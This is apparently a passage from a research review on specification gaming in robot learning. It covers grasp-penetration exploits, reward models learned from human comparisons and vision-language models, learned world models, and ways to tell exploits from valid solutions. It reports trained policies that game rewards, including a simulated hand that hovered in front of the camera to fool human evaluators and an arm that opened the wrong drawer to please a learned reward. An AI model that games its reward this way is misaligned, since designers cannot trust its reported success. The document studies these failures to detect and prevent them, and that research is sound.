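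*DeVI* (2026), which trains simulated people to handle objects, attributes overlap in grasps partly to the limited number of correction passes an engine makes in each step. When many fingers touch at once, the engine has more to correct in the same number of passes. But some visible overlap is harmless. Engines often compute contact with simplified shapes and draw the picture with detailed ones, so a finger can appear to be inside a cup when the simplified shapes are only touching. The simplified shapes can also overlap when the picture shows no overlap, so watching a video isn't a reliable way to find this exploit.

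Overlap at the start of an episode can also release energy. *DexTOG* (2025) generates grasps for particular uses, such as holding a sprayer by its trigger, and then trains policies that start from them. In these grasps, the hand penetrated the object by about 4 mm on average. With the stiffness of 10,000 N/m used for the foot, a single contact 4 mm deep would store 0.08 J. *DexTOG* gives most of its objects a mass of 300 grams. If all the stored energy went into moving one of these objects, it would fly off at 0.7 m/s.

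*DexTOG* gives a quality score of zero to any grasp in which the hand sinks more than 5 mm into the object, a looser limit than Tang and colleagues' 1 mm. UniDexGrasp, an older method in the same comparison, sank in by only 2.0 to 2.6 mm on average but scored lower on grasp quality. A designer who looked only at the quality score would prefer the deeper grasps. BimanGrasp, a method for two hands, rejects grasps whose overlaps total more than 1.5 mm, but Abuelsamen reports that overlap is still its main cause of failure.

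These limits apply to grasps before a policy has moved anything. Other papers add a penalty during training. *DexRepNet++* (2026) rewards the hand for approaching, lifting and delivering the object, and subtracts reward when the hand sinks into the object or the table. *DeVI* instead penalises the power used by the finger joints, as the earlier system MaskedManipulator did. This discourages hard, fast squeezing but doesn't measure how deep the hand sinks. If the code calculates power as torque times joint speed, a hand that has stopped moving uses no power, so it can keep pressing into the object without incurring this penalty.

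Such penalties are rare in tasks where a hand turns an object between its fingers. Abuelsamen examined the rewards of 21 methods for these tasks and found only three that included any measure of contact between hand and object. None penalised overlap during training, although one did when preparing the motions its policy would copy. None of the 113 dexterous-hand methods in the survey has a reported figure for how deep a fingertip sinks into an object while holding it under load.

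It is therefore hard to say how often hand policies exploit overlap. The penalties show that researchers worry about it, and the measured grasps show that policies could exploit it, but neither is evidence that a policy would score lower without it. A direct test would train policies for the same hand with and without a penalty, then run both with a much shorter time step. Measuring the depth of overlap need not be difficult, since NVIDIA's published code for assembly tasks already computes it.

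A penalty on overlap must also allow enough of it for any simulated sensors that depend on it. Tactile Genesis, a simulator of touch sensors, detects touch from overlap. Its contact sensor switches on when the depth passes 0.5 mm and off when it falls below 0.2 mm, so a policy trained to keep all overlap under 0.2 mm would get no touch signal from the object in its hand.

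## When the reward or the simulator is itself learned

Each exploit so far came from faulty code that a person wrote, such as a reward that measured the wrong point on a brick or a simulator that pushed a foot too hard out of the floor. A designer can instead have a program learn the reward from people's judgements, or learn the physics from recordings. The learned versions are still approximations, but their errors come from the data and from how the model generalises rather than from a particular line of code.

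### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise a good backflip without being able to write a formula for one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) proposed learning the reward from such judgements. A person can't score everything a robot does in thousands of hours of practice, so the person judges a small sample and a neural network learns to predict the judgements for the rest.

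Three processes run side by side. The policy practises in the simulator and improves by ordinary reinforcement learning on the predicted reward, r̂. Meanwhile, the program shows a person pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and the person picks the better one, calls it a tie or declines to compare them. The third process adjusts r̂ to fit the answers so far, using the formula

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

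where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training changes r̂ so that the formula assigns higher probability to the choices the person actually made. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so one careless answer can't count as overwhelming evidence.

The method nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks, using 700 comparisons from a person. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and got a less elegant flip.

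The comparisons have to continue during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Early clips show poor play, so they probably gave the reward network little basis for rating skilled play.

### The hand in front of the camera

In a grasping task, the same method produced the simulated hand that hovered between the camera and the object and so only appeared to grasp it.

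The evaluator couldn't see depth, because a single picture shows the direction of each point from the camera but not its distance. A hand 10 cm wide at half a metre fills as much of the picture as a hand 20 cm wide at one metre. The evaluator could see the fingers overlap the object, but not the gap behind them. If a clip of hovering looks the same as a clip of grasping, people will prefer it about as often, and the learned reward will score it about as highly. Hovering is also easier, because the hand doesn't have to make contact.

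This is a reward exploit, since a real hand could fool a person watching through a real camera in the same way. OpenAI reports that the researchers fixed it by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped evaluators estimate depth. The post doesn't report how many comparisons rewarded the hovering or how well the robot grasped after the fix.

DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* presents the repeated comparisons as a safeguard, because a person can spot and correct undesired behaviour. That works only if the behaviour looks wrong on screen. Krakovna and colleagues likewise suggest correcting a learned reward with further feedback. More feedback can help when the network has generalised badly from correct answers. In the grasping task, the answers were wrong, and more answers from the same camera angle would have repeated the error.

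### Reward models that watch video

Newer systems replace most of the human judging with a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text as input. The model scores the robot's success or progress from a video and the written instruction, so a designer can use one model for many tasks.

Training a reward model requires examples of failure, but most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created failure examples from successful demonstrations in two ways. They changed the instruction paired with a video, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a poor attempt at putting it on a shelf. They also cut videos off before the task was finished. Together with real failures from another dataset, this gave them about 45,000 training examples with scores from 1 to 5.

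They then tested 22 models on 2,831 robot videos with scores checked by a person. Their 8-billion-parameter model did best, with an average error of 0.67 points on the five-point scale. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robotics, had an average error of 0.91. Without the manufactured failures, their smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

They also used the rewards to train a real arm, and measured success over 20 trials per task:

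| Source of the reward | Moves a toy monkey onto a towel | Opens a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Results can be much worse when nobody has adapted the model to the task. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a nut-assembly task using only the reward from a general vision-language model. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, because the model often reported success too early. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds that paraphrasing an instruction can change the reward for the same robot movement.

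One simple precaution is to count a success only when the reward model is confident of it. The reward model in *VLAW* (2026) was too optimistic when it answered yes or no, so the researchers required it to give "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced false successes in 40 trajectories they had labelled by hand. But a threshold can separate true successes from false ones only if the model is less confident about the false ones.

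### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case where the model is about equally confident in both. They told a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already slightly open. The reward came from Robometer (*Robometer*, 2026), a model that learns from comparisons between trajectories. It estimated the probability of success from eight frames of each attempt.

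The researchers started from a policy that had never trained on a learned reward. They did five training runs with Robometer's score as the reward and five with the simulator's own measure of task completion, with 5,040 attempts in each run. They then tested every trained policy from the same 512 starting conditions. The simulator recorded which drawer had moved, so the test didn't depend on Robometer.

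| Outcome | Before training | Mean Robometer score before training | After training on Robometer | After training on true completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the middle drawer | 17% | 0.64 | 27% | 31% |
| Opens the upper drawer instead | 14% | 0.61 | 25% | 16% |
| Other failure | 69% | about 0.18 | 48% | 53% |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 11 points. A designer who tracked only success would have missed the second increase and concluded that the reward worked.

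Robometer also looks accurate in the usual test, which compares a random success with a random failure from the untrained policy's attempts. It scores the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures are easy to recognise because the arm achieves very little. When the failure involves the wrong drawer, Robometer scores the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

To explain why both outcomes grew, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training that maximises reward but penalises departures from the starting policy. For the best policy under this trade-off, the probability of each trajectory is proportional to

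(its old probability) × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. As a rough check, suppose every attempt earns exactly the mean score for its outcome, and take β = 0.5 for illustration. The formula then gives 30% successes, 23% wrong drawers and 47% other failures, close to what training produced. An outcome doesn't have to score higher than success to become more common. Under weak optimisation, it only has to score above the average of the attempts it can replace.

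Stronger optimisation can make this worse. In a variant where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences, some attempts at the wrong drawer received the highest scores. One training algorithm made the policy favour those attempts, and the success rate fell.

A different reward model didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues had changed the instructions in their training data partly to make the model's scores depend on them, yet their RoboReward 8B gave successful attempts and wrong-drawer attempts the same mean score of 0.95. Training with its rewards raised wrong-drawer openings by 12 points. Robometer's published training recipe did no better. It ends an episode once the predicted probability of success passes 0.6, which happened in Luo and colleagues' tests for 73% of true successes and 89% of wrong-drawer attempts.

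This complicates one of Lee and colleagues' findings. In their simulated tasks, more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83, and they conclude that a reward model's accuracy on recorded episodes predicts its usefulness in training. Accuracy can predict the success rate even while one particular kind of failure becomes more common.

The fault also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per reward. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before training, 24% after training on Robometer and 10% after training on true completion.

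### Checking and repairing a learned reward

A designer can also use this explanation to run a test before training. The designer lets the starting policy make a few hundred attempts, labels the outcomes and checks whether any harmful outcome scores above the attempts it competes with. In a second task, the arm had to stack a red cube that sat next to a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would favour the decoy only when it sat in that position. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the two others. The test gave the right prediction in all nine of their studies, though they made two of the predictions after training. The test requires the designer to know which failures to label.

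To fix this, they use the simulator to put every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started after each attempt. They then render the frames again and have Robometer score those instead. An open upper drawer then appears undisturbed and earns no credit. With this reward, success rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer openings by only 2, about the same as with the true completion signal. A simpler rule, which gave zero reward whenever an unmentioned object moved, failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

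The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't be used when a robot trains in the real world. It also wouldn't have helped with the grasping hand, which never had to move the wrong object.

### An agent that learned in a dream

The simulator can be learned too. A world model is a network that predicts the next observation from earlier observations and an action. If it also predicts the reward, a policy can be trained entirely on its predictions.

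In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a learned simulator of a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived. They recorded 10,000 games played at random, then trained a network to predict a compressed version of the next frame and whether the player would die. They evolved a small controller inside this simulator and moved it to the actual game.

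In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters in the learned simulator from firing in some games. If a fireball began to form, certain movements made it disappear, which doesn't happen in the real game. They explain that such a policy usually visits states unlike those in the training data, where the model is wrong. The controller also received the network's internal memory as an input, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the model's predictions.

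To fix this, they made the imagined game less predictable. The network gives a range of possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program picks among them.

| Temperature | Mean score in the learned game | Mean score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

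Random play scores about 210 in the actual game, and the maximum is 2,100. At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost perfectly in the imagined game but was useless in the actual one. At a temperature of 0.10, the imagined monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it had no fireballs to learn from, and the first row isn't evidence of a clever exploit. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made particular errors harder to rely on, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn.

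### Robots that practise in generated video

Recent world models for robots generate video of what a camera would show if the arm carried out a given action. They can depict towels and other soft objects that are hard to model by hand, but they make errors in contact. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, describe objects that duplicate when grasped, or that vanish or deform when touched.

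In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies inside such a model. Each policy takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs arm movements. A small classifier processes the generated frames and gives a reward if it classifies the task as complete, so both the simulator and the reward are learned. The researchers warn that a policy can exploit imagined successes, such as a grasp that works in the generated video but fails on the robot.

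They take three main precautions. The first is a steadier video model, which always receives the real first frame of the episode as a reference. It was also trained with mild noise added to its other input frames so that it would tolerate its own small errors.

The second is to shorten the video the model has to generate. The model builds each new stretch on its own previous output, so mistakes accumulate. If each stretch had a 5% chance of going wrong, a run of 20 would be entirely right only 36% of the time, compared with 86% for a run of three. Jiang and colleagues therefore start some rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the original policy tends to fail.

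The third is fresh data. They first train the world model on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy and improve the policy inside it. Then they run the improved policy outside the model, record 1,000 more trajectories and update the model before training continues.

They tested these measures on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, so in these tests the world model imitates a hand-written simulator. The table gives average success on two groups of tasks:

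| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 50.0% |
| 1,500 trajectories from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 trajectories from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 fresh, all rollouts from the start of the task | 79.7% |
| 1,500 original and 1,000 fresh, some rollouts from later frames | 82.5% |

A thousand extra trajectories from the improved policy added 6.7 points, compared with 1.7 for a thousand from the old policy. Before the model was updated, success in the imagined tasks could keep rising while success outside the model lagged. The two agreed better afterwards. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how many imagined successes were false. Most of the improvement over the original policy came before any fresh data was added, so the first model was already useful despite its errors.

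On real robots, average success rose from 51% to 80% on a Franka arm and from 16% to 29% on a less precise AgileX Piper, with 90 trials per arm. An earlier method, WMPO, reached 65% and 19%. WMPO also uses a different video model, so this comparison doesn't show how much the precautions contributed.

Unlike these measures, an uncertainty penalty lowers the policy's reward for entering situations where the model is unreliable. It replaces the reward r with r − λu, where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, the reward for an imagined success falls from 1 to 0.9 if u is 0.1, and to 0.4 if u is 0.6. *HaWMPO* (2026) similarly uses a second model to score how far a generated video seems to be hallucinated, and passes that score to policy training. The penalty depends on how accurate u is, so if another network supplies u, a policy can still exploit errors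 that this network misses.

### Where the errors are

A hand-written physics engine makes the same error whenever the same conditions recur. For example, a programmer can calculate the energy that explicit Euler integration adds before any training. Rerunning a suspicious policy with a shorter time step can also reveal whether it depends on the error. A learned world model has no equivalent setting that reliably makes it more accurate, and its errors depend on which situations its training data covered.

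A learned simulator's accuracy depends on which situations its training data covers. Yin and colleagues trained one video model on six hours of human demonstrations and another on six hours of a robot playing with objects unsupervised. They measured prediction error by how different the predicted and real images looked. On successful attempts, the two models' errors differed by only about 2%, but on missed grasps, the model trained on play had an error about 18% lower. Demonstrations contain few missed grasps, so a model that learns from them has little basis for predicting that a poor grasp will fail.

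Policy training makes thin data a bigger problem because it changes which states the robot visits. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed learned simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits. If the simulator wrongly shows success there, training makes the policy repeat the behaviour that led there, so an error that was rare in the original data can become common. For this reason, World-VLA-Loop, a system the survey describes, feeds the updated policy's experience back into its world model, as Jiang and colleagues do.

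This contrast has exceptions. Sims's swimmers also triggered their engine's error by moving faster than he had expected. And opening the wrong drawer was not rare, since the starting policy did it in 14% of attempts. Luo and colleagues suspect that the reward model's own training data had too few examples of the right action on the wrong object.

When a policy trains with both a learned simulator and a learned reward, either one can produce a false success. The simulator may generate video of a successful grasp that would fail in reality, or it may correctly show a failure that the reward classifier scores as a success. A designer can check which happened by running the same actions on the real robot and giving the classifier the recording. If the robot fails and the classifier still scores a success, the reward is at fault. If the classifier scores a failure, the generated video is probably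 at fault, and the designer needs more real recordings of those actions before training continues.

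## Telling an exploit from a valid surprise

Before tracing an unexpected behaviour to a flaw in the reward or the simulator, a designer has to decide whether it is a false success. Some unexpected behaviours are good solutions that nobody had thought of. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, for example, evolved controllers on small physical robots with two wheels and two light sensors, to see whether evolution would find a classic design for driving towards a light, in which each sensor powers the opposite wheel. Lehman and colleagues report that some robots backed into the light instead, and others reached it by spinning in loops. Spinning kept working at high motor speeds, where the classic design failed, even though it looks wasteful. It also coped better with differences between individual robots and was less likely to leave them stuck in corners.

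### Two tests

Two tests separate the spinning robots from the exploits. The physics test is whether the behaviour would still earn its score under real physics. The acceptance test is whether the designer, after seeing the behaviour, would accept the result if the physics were right. Without that condition, designers would reject anything physically impossible, and the acceptance test would mostly repeat the physics test.

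| | The designer would accept it | The designer would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Works under real physics** | Wheeled robots spin towards a light | An arm flips a brick instead of stacking it |
| **Fails under real physics** | Soft robots vibrate across the floor | Video-game robots wiggle up a wall |

The soft robots are in the left column because they covered ground, as their designers wanted. The robots in *NERO* fail both tests because a real robot couldn't climb a wall by wiggling, and the players wanted the robots to go around the wall.

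A designer who sees only the outcome can easily accept an impossible result. Feldt's simulated aircraft stopped smoothly, as he wanted. He became suspicious because he had expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

### Elbows, fingers and a dead motor

Some cases are harder to classify. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), by Antoine Cully and colleagues, describes a method meant to help a six-legged robot recover from damage, such as a broken leg, in under two minutes. The method starts by building a map of many different gaits in simulation. The search records the fraction of time each of the six feet touches the ground and keeps the fastest gait it finds for each combination of fractions.

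One combination required each of the robot's six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time, which the team thought was impossible. The search found a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the robot's starting position didn't count.

The gait passes the acceptance test if the map is meant to help a damaged robot, because a robot that can't use its feet needs another way to move. It would fail if the robot had to carry a camera on its back. It's unclear whether the gait passes the physics test, because Lehman and colleagues describe it only in simulation, and a real robot might damage itself while flipping over. The recovery method limits the effect of simulation errors by treating the simulated speeds as predictions. After damage, the robot tries a promising gait, replaces the predicted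 speed with the measured one and chooses again. A gait that works only in simulation would therefore waste a trial and then lose its high rating.

In the second case, Ecarlat and colleagues used the same kind of search to find ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places as possible. They then disabled the gripper so it couldn't open or close, and expected the arm to only push the box clumsily. Instead, the arm pushed the box towards its own base and swept the closed gripper across the table into it. The impact forced the fingers open around the box, and the arm carried it away.

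A real gripper might do this if an outside force can push its fingers apart and something then presses them closed again. A motor set to hold the fingers closed would give way and then press them back together, with force up to its torque limit, but stiff gears might block the movement or break. Lehman and colleagues don't mention a hardware trial or say whether the original arm was simulated. They write that the behaviour undermined the experimenters' intent, which was to see what the arm could do without grasping. Someone whose arm had a broken gripper would probably find the behaviour useful.

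In 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to move a simulated arm, OSCAR-6, to a target in mid-air. After they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The change had accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, so the arm couldn't turn directly towards distant targets. Instead, it learned to move its elbow slowly away from the target and then whip it back, which turned the whole robot a little, and to repeat this until it reached the target. Lehman and colleagues report this behaviour only in simulation.

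Whether a real arm could do the same depends on friction in the dead joint. Assume the joint turns about a vertical axis, so gravity doesn't affect the turn, and resists motion with a torque proportional to its speed. If L is the arm's angular momentum about that axis and c is the strength of the friction, then over any stretch of movement

change in L = −c × (net turn)

If the arm is at rest before and after, L is zero both times, so the net turn must also be zero. The whip would swing the arm round, but the arm would drift back before it settled. Dry friction, by contrast, holds the joint still until the torque passes a threshold. The slow movement can stay below that threshold, while a hard stop at the end of the whip exceeds it and turns the arm. Real joints have dry friction, so the trick is plausible on hardware. If the 1996 simulator had no dry friction, a lasting turn would point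 to an error in its physics.

Lehman and colleagues class elbow walking as a valid solution, but put the forced gripper and the dead motor under "unintended debugging", along with Feldt's aircraft. That label fairly describes the researchers' experience, since the arm's odd whipping led them to a bug. But the arm reached its targets despite the bug, whereas Feldt's controllers scored well because of one. A designer can check for this difference by repairing the fault and rerunning the search. Fixing the number overflow would take away the aircraft controllers' perfect scores, while fixing the motor would make the arm's task easier, as the earlier, faster experiments show.

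### A push instead of a grasp

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The model first learned to copy demonstrations, then improved through reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, it grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can into place instead. It also learned to push in tasks that called for placing one object to the left or right of another.

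Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut", and present it as a discovery. They explain that pushing earns the same reward as grasping, so the model can use either. Their training settings also encouraged new movements. They made the model's choices more random during training and, according to the conference version of *SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), removed the usual penalty for departing from the starting policy.

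Success at moving the can rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, but this counts grasps and pushes together, so it doesn't show how much pushing helped. The demonstrations still mattered, although none showed a push. Without any demonstrations, the model never succeeded by chance, and reinforcement learning left it at 0%. The demonstrations may have helped because a fumbled grasp sometimes knocked the can into the right place and earned the full reward.

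If the task is to get the can next to the pot, as Li and colleagues state, the push passes the acceptance test. The demonstrations make this less certain, because they might show either one possible way to do the task or the way the designer wants it done. Someone who lifts a can may have a reason that the reward leaves out, such as keeping a full can from spilling or avoiding scratches on the table.

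Pushing a can is also physically ordinary, but a push that works in simulation could tip a real can over if the friction is different. The team tried four tasks on real arms, and none were tasks where they had seen pushing. In those trials, reinforcement learning raised average success from 17.5% to 38.5%, so much of what the models learned in simulation was useful on hardware. But the success rate for placing an empty cup was 94.2% in simulation and only 10% on the real arms. The real backgrounds were new to the model and may have confused it, so this gap isn't evidence of an exploit, but it does mean that a high success rate in simulation can't replace the physics test.

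### A circuit that worked on one chip

Even a trial on real hardware can be too narrow. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a chip that software can rewire. The goal was to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one, and after 5,000 generations one circuit did so perfectly.

Lehman and colleagues report that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of the particular chip it ran on. Disabling parts that weren't connected to the main circuit reduced its performance, apparently because they had been influencing it electromagnetically.

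Thompson's circuit passes the physics test as stated because it worked on a physical device. It also passes the acceptance test if the designer looks only at its answers. But suppose it is always right on its own chip and guesses on any other, where it is right half the time. Its average accuracy over 100 chips, including its own, would be 50.5%. A designer who plans to make more than one device therefore needs a stricter physics test that checks whether the behaviour works in all the conditions in which it will run. In the notation used for the two substitutions, P* has to stand for a range of real conditions rather than a single one.

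Watson and Ficici's spinning robots come closer to meeting this stricter test because spinning worked despite differences between robots. A solution can also depend on a consistent quirk of the software. Babak Hodjat's evolved rules for routing a signal looked too few to do the job, but they gave the right answer for every possible input. They relied on the order in which his software evaluated rules, so the solution is sound unless someone moves the rules to a program that evaluates them in a different order.

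### Ingenuity or failure

Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways of looking at specification gaming. Researchers who develop learning algorithms want an agent to achieve whatever objective they give it, whether or not it uses a loophole. For them, finding a loophole is a good sign because it demonstrates the algorithm's ingenuity. But someone who wants the agent to stack bricks sees the same behaviour as a failure.

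They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped brick at one end and Move 37 at the other. The Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move surprised experts and turned out to be pivotal. They write that there is no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution.

Move 37 is an unusually easy case, however, because the rules of Go define winning exactly and a simulated board behaves just like a real one. A designer who wants to win has no reason to reject a legal winning move, and the program has no errors in simulated physics to exploit. Robot tasks rarely have either an exact definition of success or a simulator that matches reality.

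The flipped brick is also a doubtful sign of ingenuity, because a finished stack would probably have earned more even under the faulty reward. A loophole is better evidence of an algorithm's ingenuity when it earns more of the coded reward than the intended behaviour would, as circling did for the boat in Coast Runners.

Krakovna and colleagues are right that no formula separates the two ends of the spectrum, but most of the uncertainty is in the acceptance test. Once the designer has chosen the conditions that matter, experiments can show whether a result passes the physics test. Whether the result is acceptable depends on what the designer wanted it for, as the forced gripper shows.

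### Judging after the fact

The acceptance test seems to let designers change the goal after seeing a behaviour. If two behaviours both satisfy the objective they wrote, they can still call the one they like a discovery and the one they dislike an exploit.

But designers often have requirements they never thought to write down. Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as the best designs from an earlier study, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had set a maximum thickness, yet rejecting that lens didn't change the goal, because any optical engineer would have ruled it out if asked beforehand. This suggests a fairer version of the acceptance test, which is whether the designer would have given the same answer if someone had described the behaviour before training.

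People are bad at reconstructing what they would have said before they saw a result. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known. They also treat surprise as a fact about the experimenter's expectations, so being surprised by a behaviour can't show whether the behaviour is good or bad.

A written record helps, but it's better to record the purpose than a list of forbidden behaviours. Cully and colleagues could hardly have thought to allow or forbid elbow walking, since they believed it was impossible. A note that the map should help a robot that might lose the use of any leg would have been enough to settle whether elbow walking was valid.

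Designers can also check a verdict by stating the reason for it as a general rule and applying that rule to familiar behaviour. For example, a designer who rejects pushing because a full can might spill should also reject a grasp that tilts the can too far. The designer can then add a tilt limit to the success test for the next round of training, though a gentle push might still pass.

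## What happens to exploited behaviour on a real robot

A reward exploit obeys real physics, so it should still work when the policy moves to hardware, whereas a simulator exploit should stop working. Researchers have rarely tested either prediction directly, because someone who spots an exploit in simulation has little reason to try it on an expensive robot.

The best evidence about reward exploits comes from the arm that opened the wrong drawer. Training on a faulty learned reward made this mistake more common both in simulation and on the real Franka arm. The behaviour carried over because opening a drawer relies on ordinary physics. Popov and colleagues describe the flipped brick only in simulation.

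Much of the evidence on simulator exploits is expert judgement. In *Reconciling Reality through Simulation*, Li, Torne and colleagues (2024) scanned real rooms and objects into a simulator to train policies for a real robot arm. When they used reinforcement learning without demonstrations, the policy opened a simulated toaster by pushing on its bottom, which worked because the toaster's joint was slightly out of place in the model. They judge that the trick would not transfer, which is very likely right, but they did not measure it.

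A policy that doesn't exploit the simulator can still fail on a real robot because of the reality gap, so failure alone doesn't prove an exploit. To prove one, researchers have to show that the policy's score came from a particular simulator error, for example by correcting the error and running the same policy again.

### A joint that shakes

Some behaviour should transfer only partly. Suppose a policy acts 50 times a second and reverses a motor's command on every turn, so that the command completes 25 cycles a second. Many simulators let the motor respond at once, but a real motor lags behind. In a simple model of this lag, a joint told to swing back and forth *f* times a second moves by a fraction

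1 / √(1 + (2πfτ)²)

of the commanded amount, where τ measures how slowly the motor responds. With τ = 0.02 seconds, the joint makes 99% of a swing that takes one second but only about 30% of a swing at 25 cycles a second. If a simulated robot moved forward by shaking its legs, the real one might creep forward slowly or just shake.

The shaking can still harm the motor. The heat in its windings depends on the square of the current, so a current alternating between +10 and −10 amps produces as much heat as a steady 10 amps, even though its average torque is zero. Gears also have a little slack, so their teeth knock together when the joint changes direction, which could mean 180,000 knocks an hour at 50 reversals a second. This argument is based on how motors and gears work, and direct measurements of the wear that learned chatter causes are missing.

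### Why the best simulated score is usually too high

Even if a simulator's scores are right on average, its score for the policy that training selects will be too high. Suppose many policies would do equally well on the real robot, and each one's simulated score has an independent random error with mean zero. The policy with the highest simulated score is then the one with the most favourable error.

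| Policies compared | Average amount by which the simulator overrates the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5*s* |
| 100 | 2.5*s* |
| 10,000 | 3.9*s* |

For example, if every policy would succeed half the time on the robot and *s* is 5 percentage points, the best of 10,000 policies would appear to succeed about 69% of the time, an overestimate called optimisation bias.

In practice, policies differ in quality, so choosing by simulated score usually helps. If the policies' real values are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation three times that of the errors, about 90% of the top scorer's simulated lead over the average policy is real. If the two standard deviations are equal, only half of the lead is real.

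However, the normal distribution understates how large simulator errors can be. Sims's simulator could multiply a fast-moving limb's energy many times over, an error far larger than any in the table. Training also moves step by step towards higher scores instead of drawing policies at random, so once it finds an error that raises the score slightly, it can refine the behaviour that uses it.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, give a formal version. They treat the simulator's masses, friction coefficients and other parameters, written together as ξ, as random. J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of a policy with parameters θ in simulator ξ, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average over *n* simulators drawn for training. The bias is

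E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ]

The first term is the best score that training can achieve on the sampled simulators, averaged over possible samples. The second is the best score that any single policy can achieve across all the simulators it might be run in.

The difference is never negative, because on any given sample the highest score is at least as high as the score of the policy that is best across all simulators. Averaged over all samples, that policy's score equals the second term, so the first term can't be smaller.

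Muratore and colleagues illustrate the idea with a passenger in a catapult on either Mars or Venus. The passenger can adjust only the spring and wants to be thrown as low as possible. To use simple numbers, suppose the ideal setting is 0 on Mars and 1 on Venus, both planets are equally likely, and a setting that is off by *d* throws the passenger *d*² metres high. The best compromise is 0.5, which throws the passenger 0.25 metres high on either planet.

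A passenger who has practised once, on Mars, picks 0 and expects not to leave the ground. But the next trip might be to Venus, so the average height is 0.5 metres. After *n* practice trips to randomly chosen planets, the passenger on average expects a height of 0.25 × (1 − 1/*n*) metres but reaches 0.25 × (1 + 1/*n*). With ten trips, the expected height is 0.225 metres and the actual height is 0.275. The bias is 0.25/*n*, so it shrinks as practice becomes more varied. Muratore and colleagues prove that, in general, the bias never grows when training uses more simulators.

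They also use the idea to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm estimates how much better some other policy could do on a set of sampled simulators and keeps training until that gap is small. They report that the resulting policies worked without further training on two real devices, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart.

### Sliding along walls in Habitat

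The best measured case of a simulator exploit comes from navigation. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) studied Habitat, a simulator in which a robot moves through 3D scans of buildings. The policy receives camera images and the distance and direction to a goal. It can move forward by 25 cm, turn by 30 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal.

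When the simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along it. If it hit the wall at 45 degrees, a 25 cm move would carry it about 18 cm along the wall. The real robot in the study, a LoCoBot, has bump sensors that make it stop on contact, so it would not slide.

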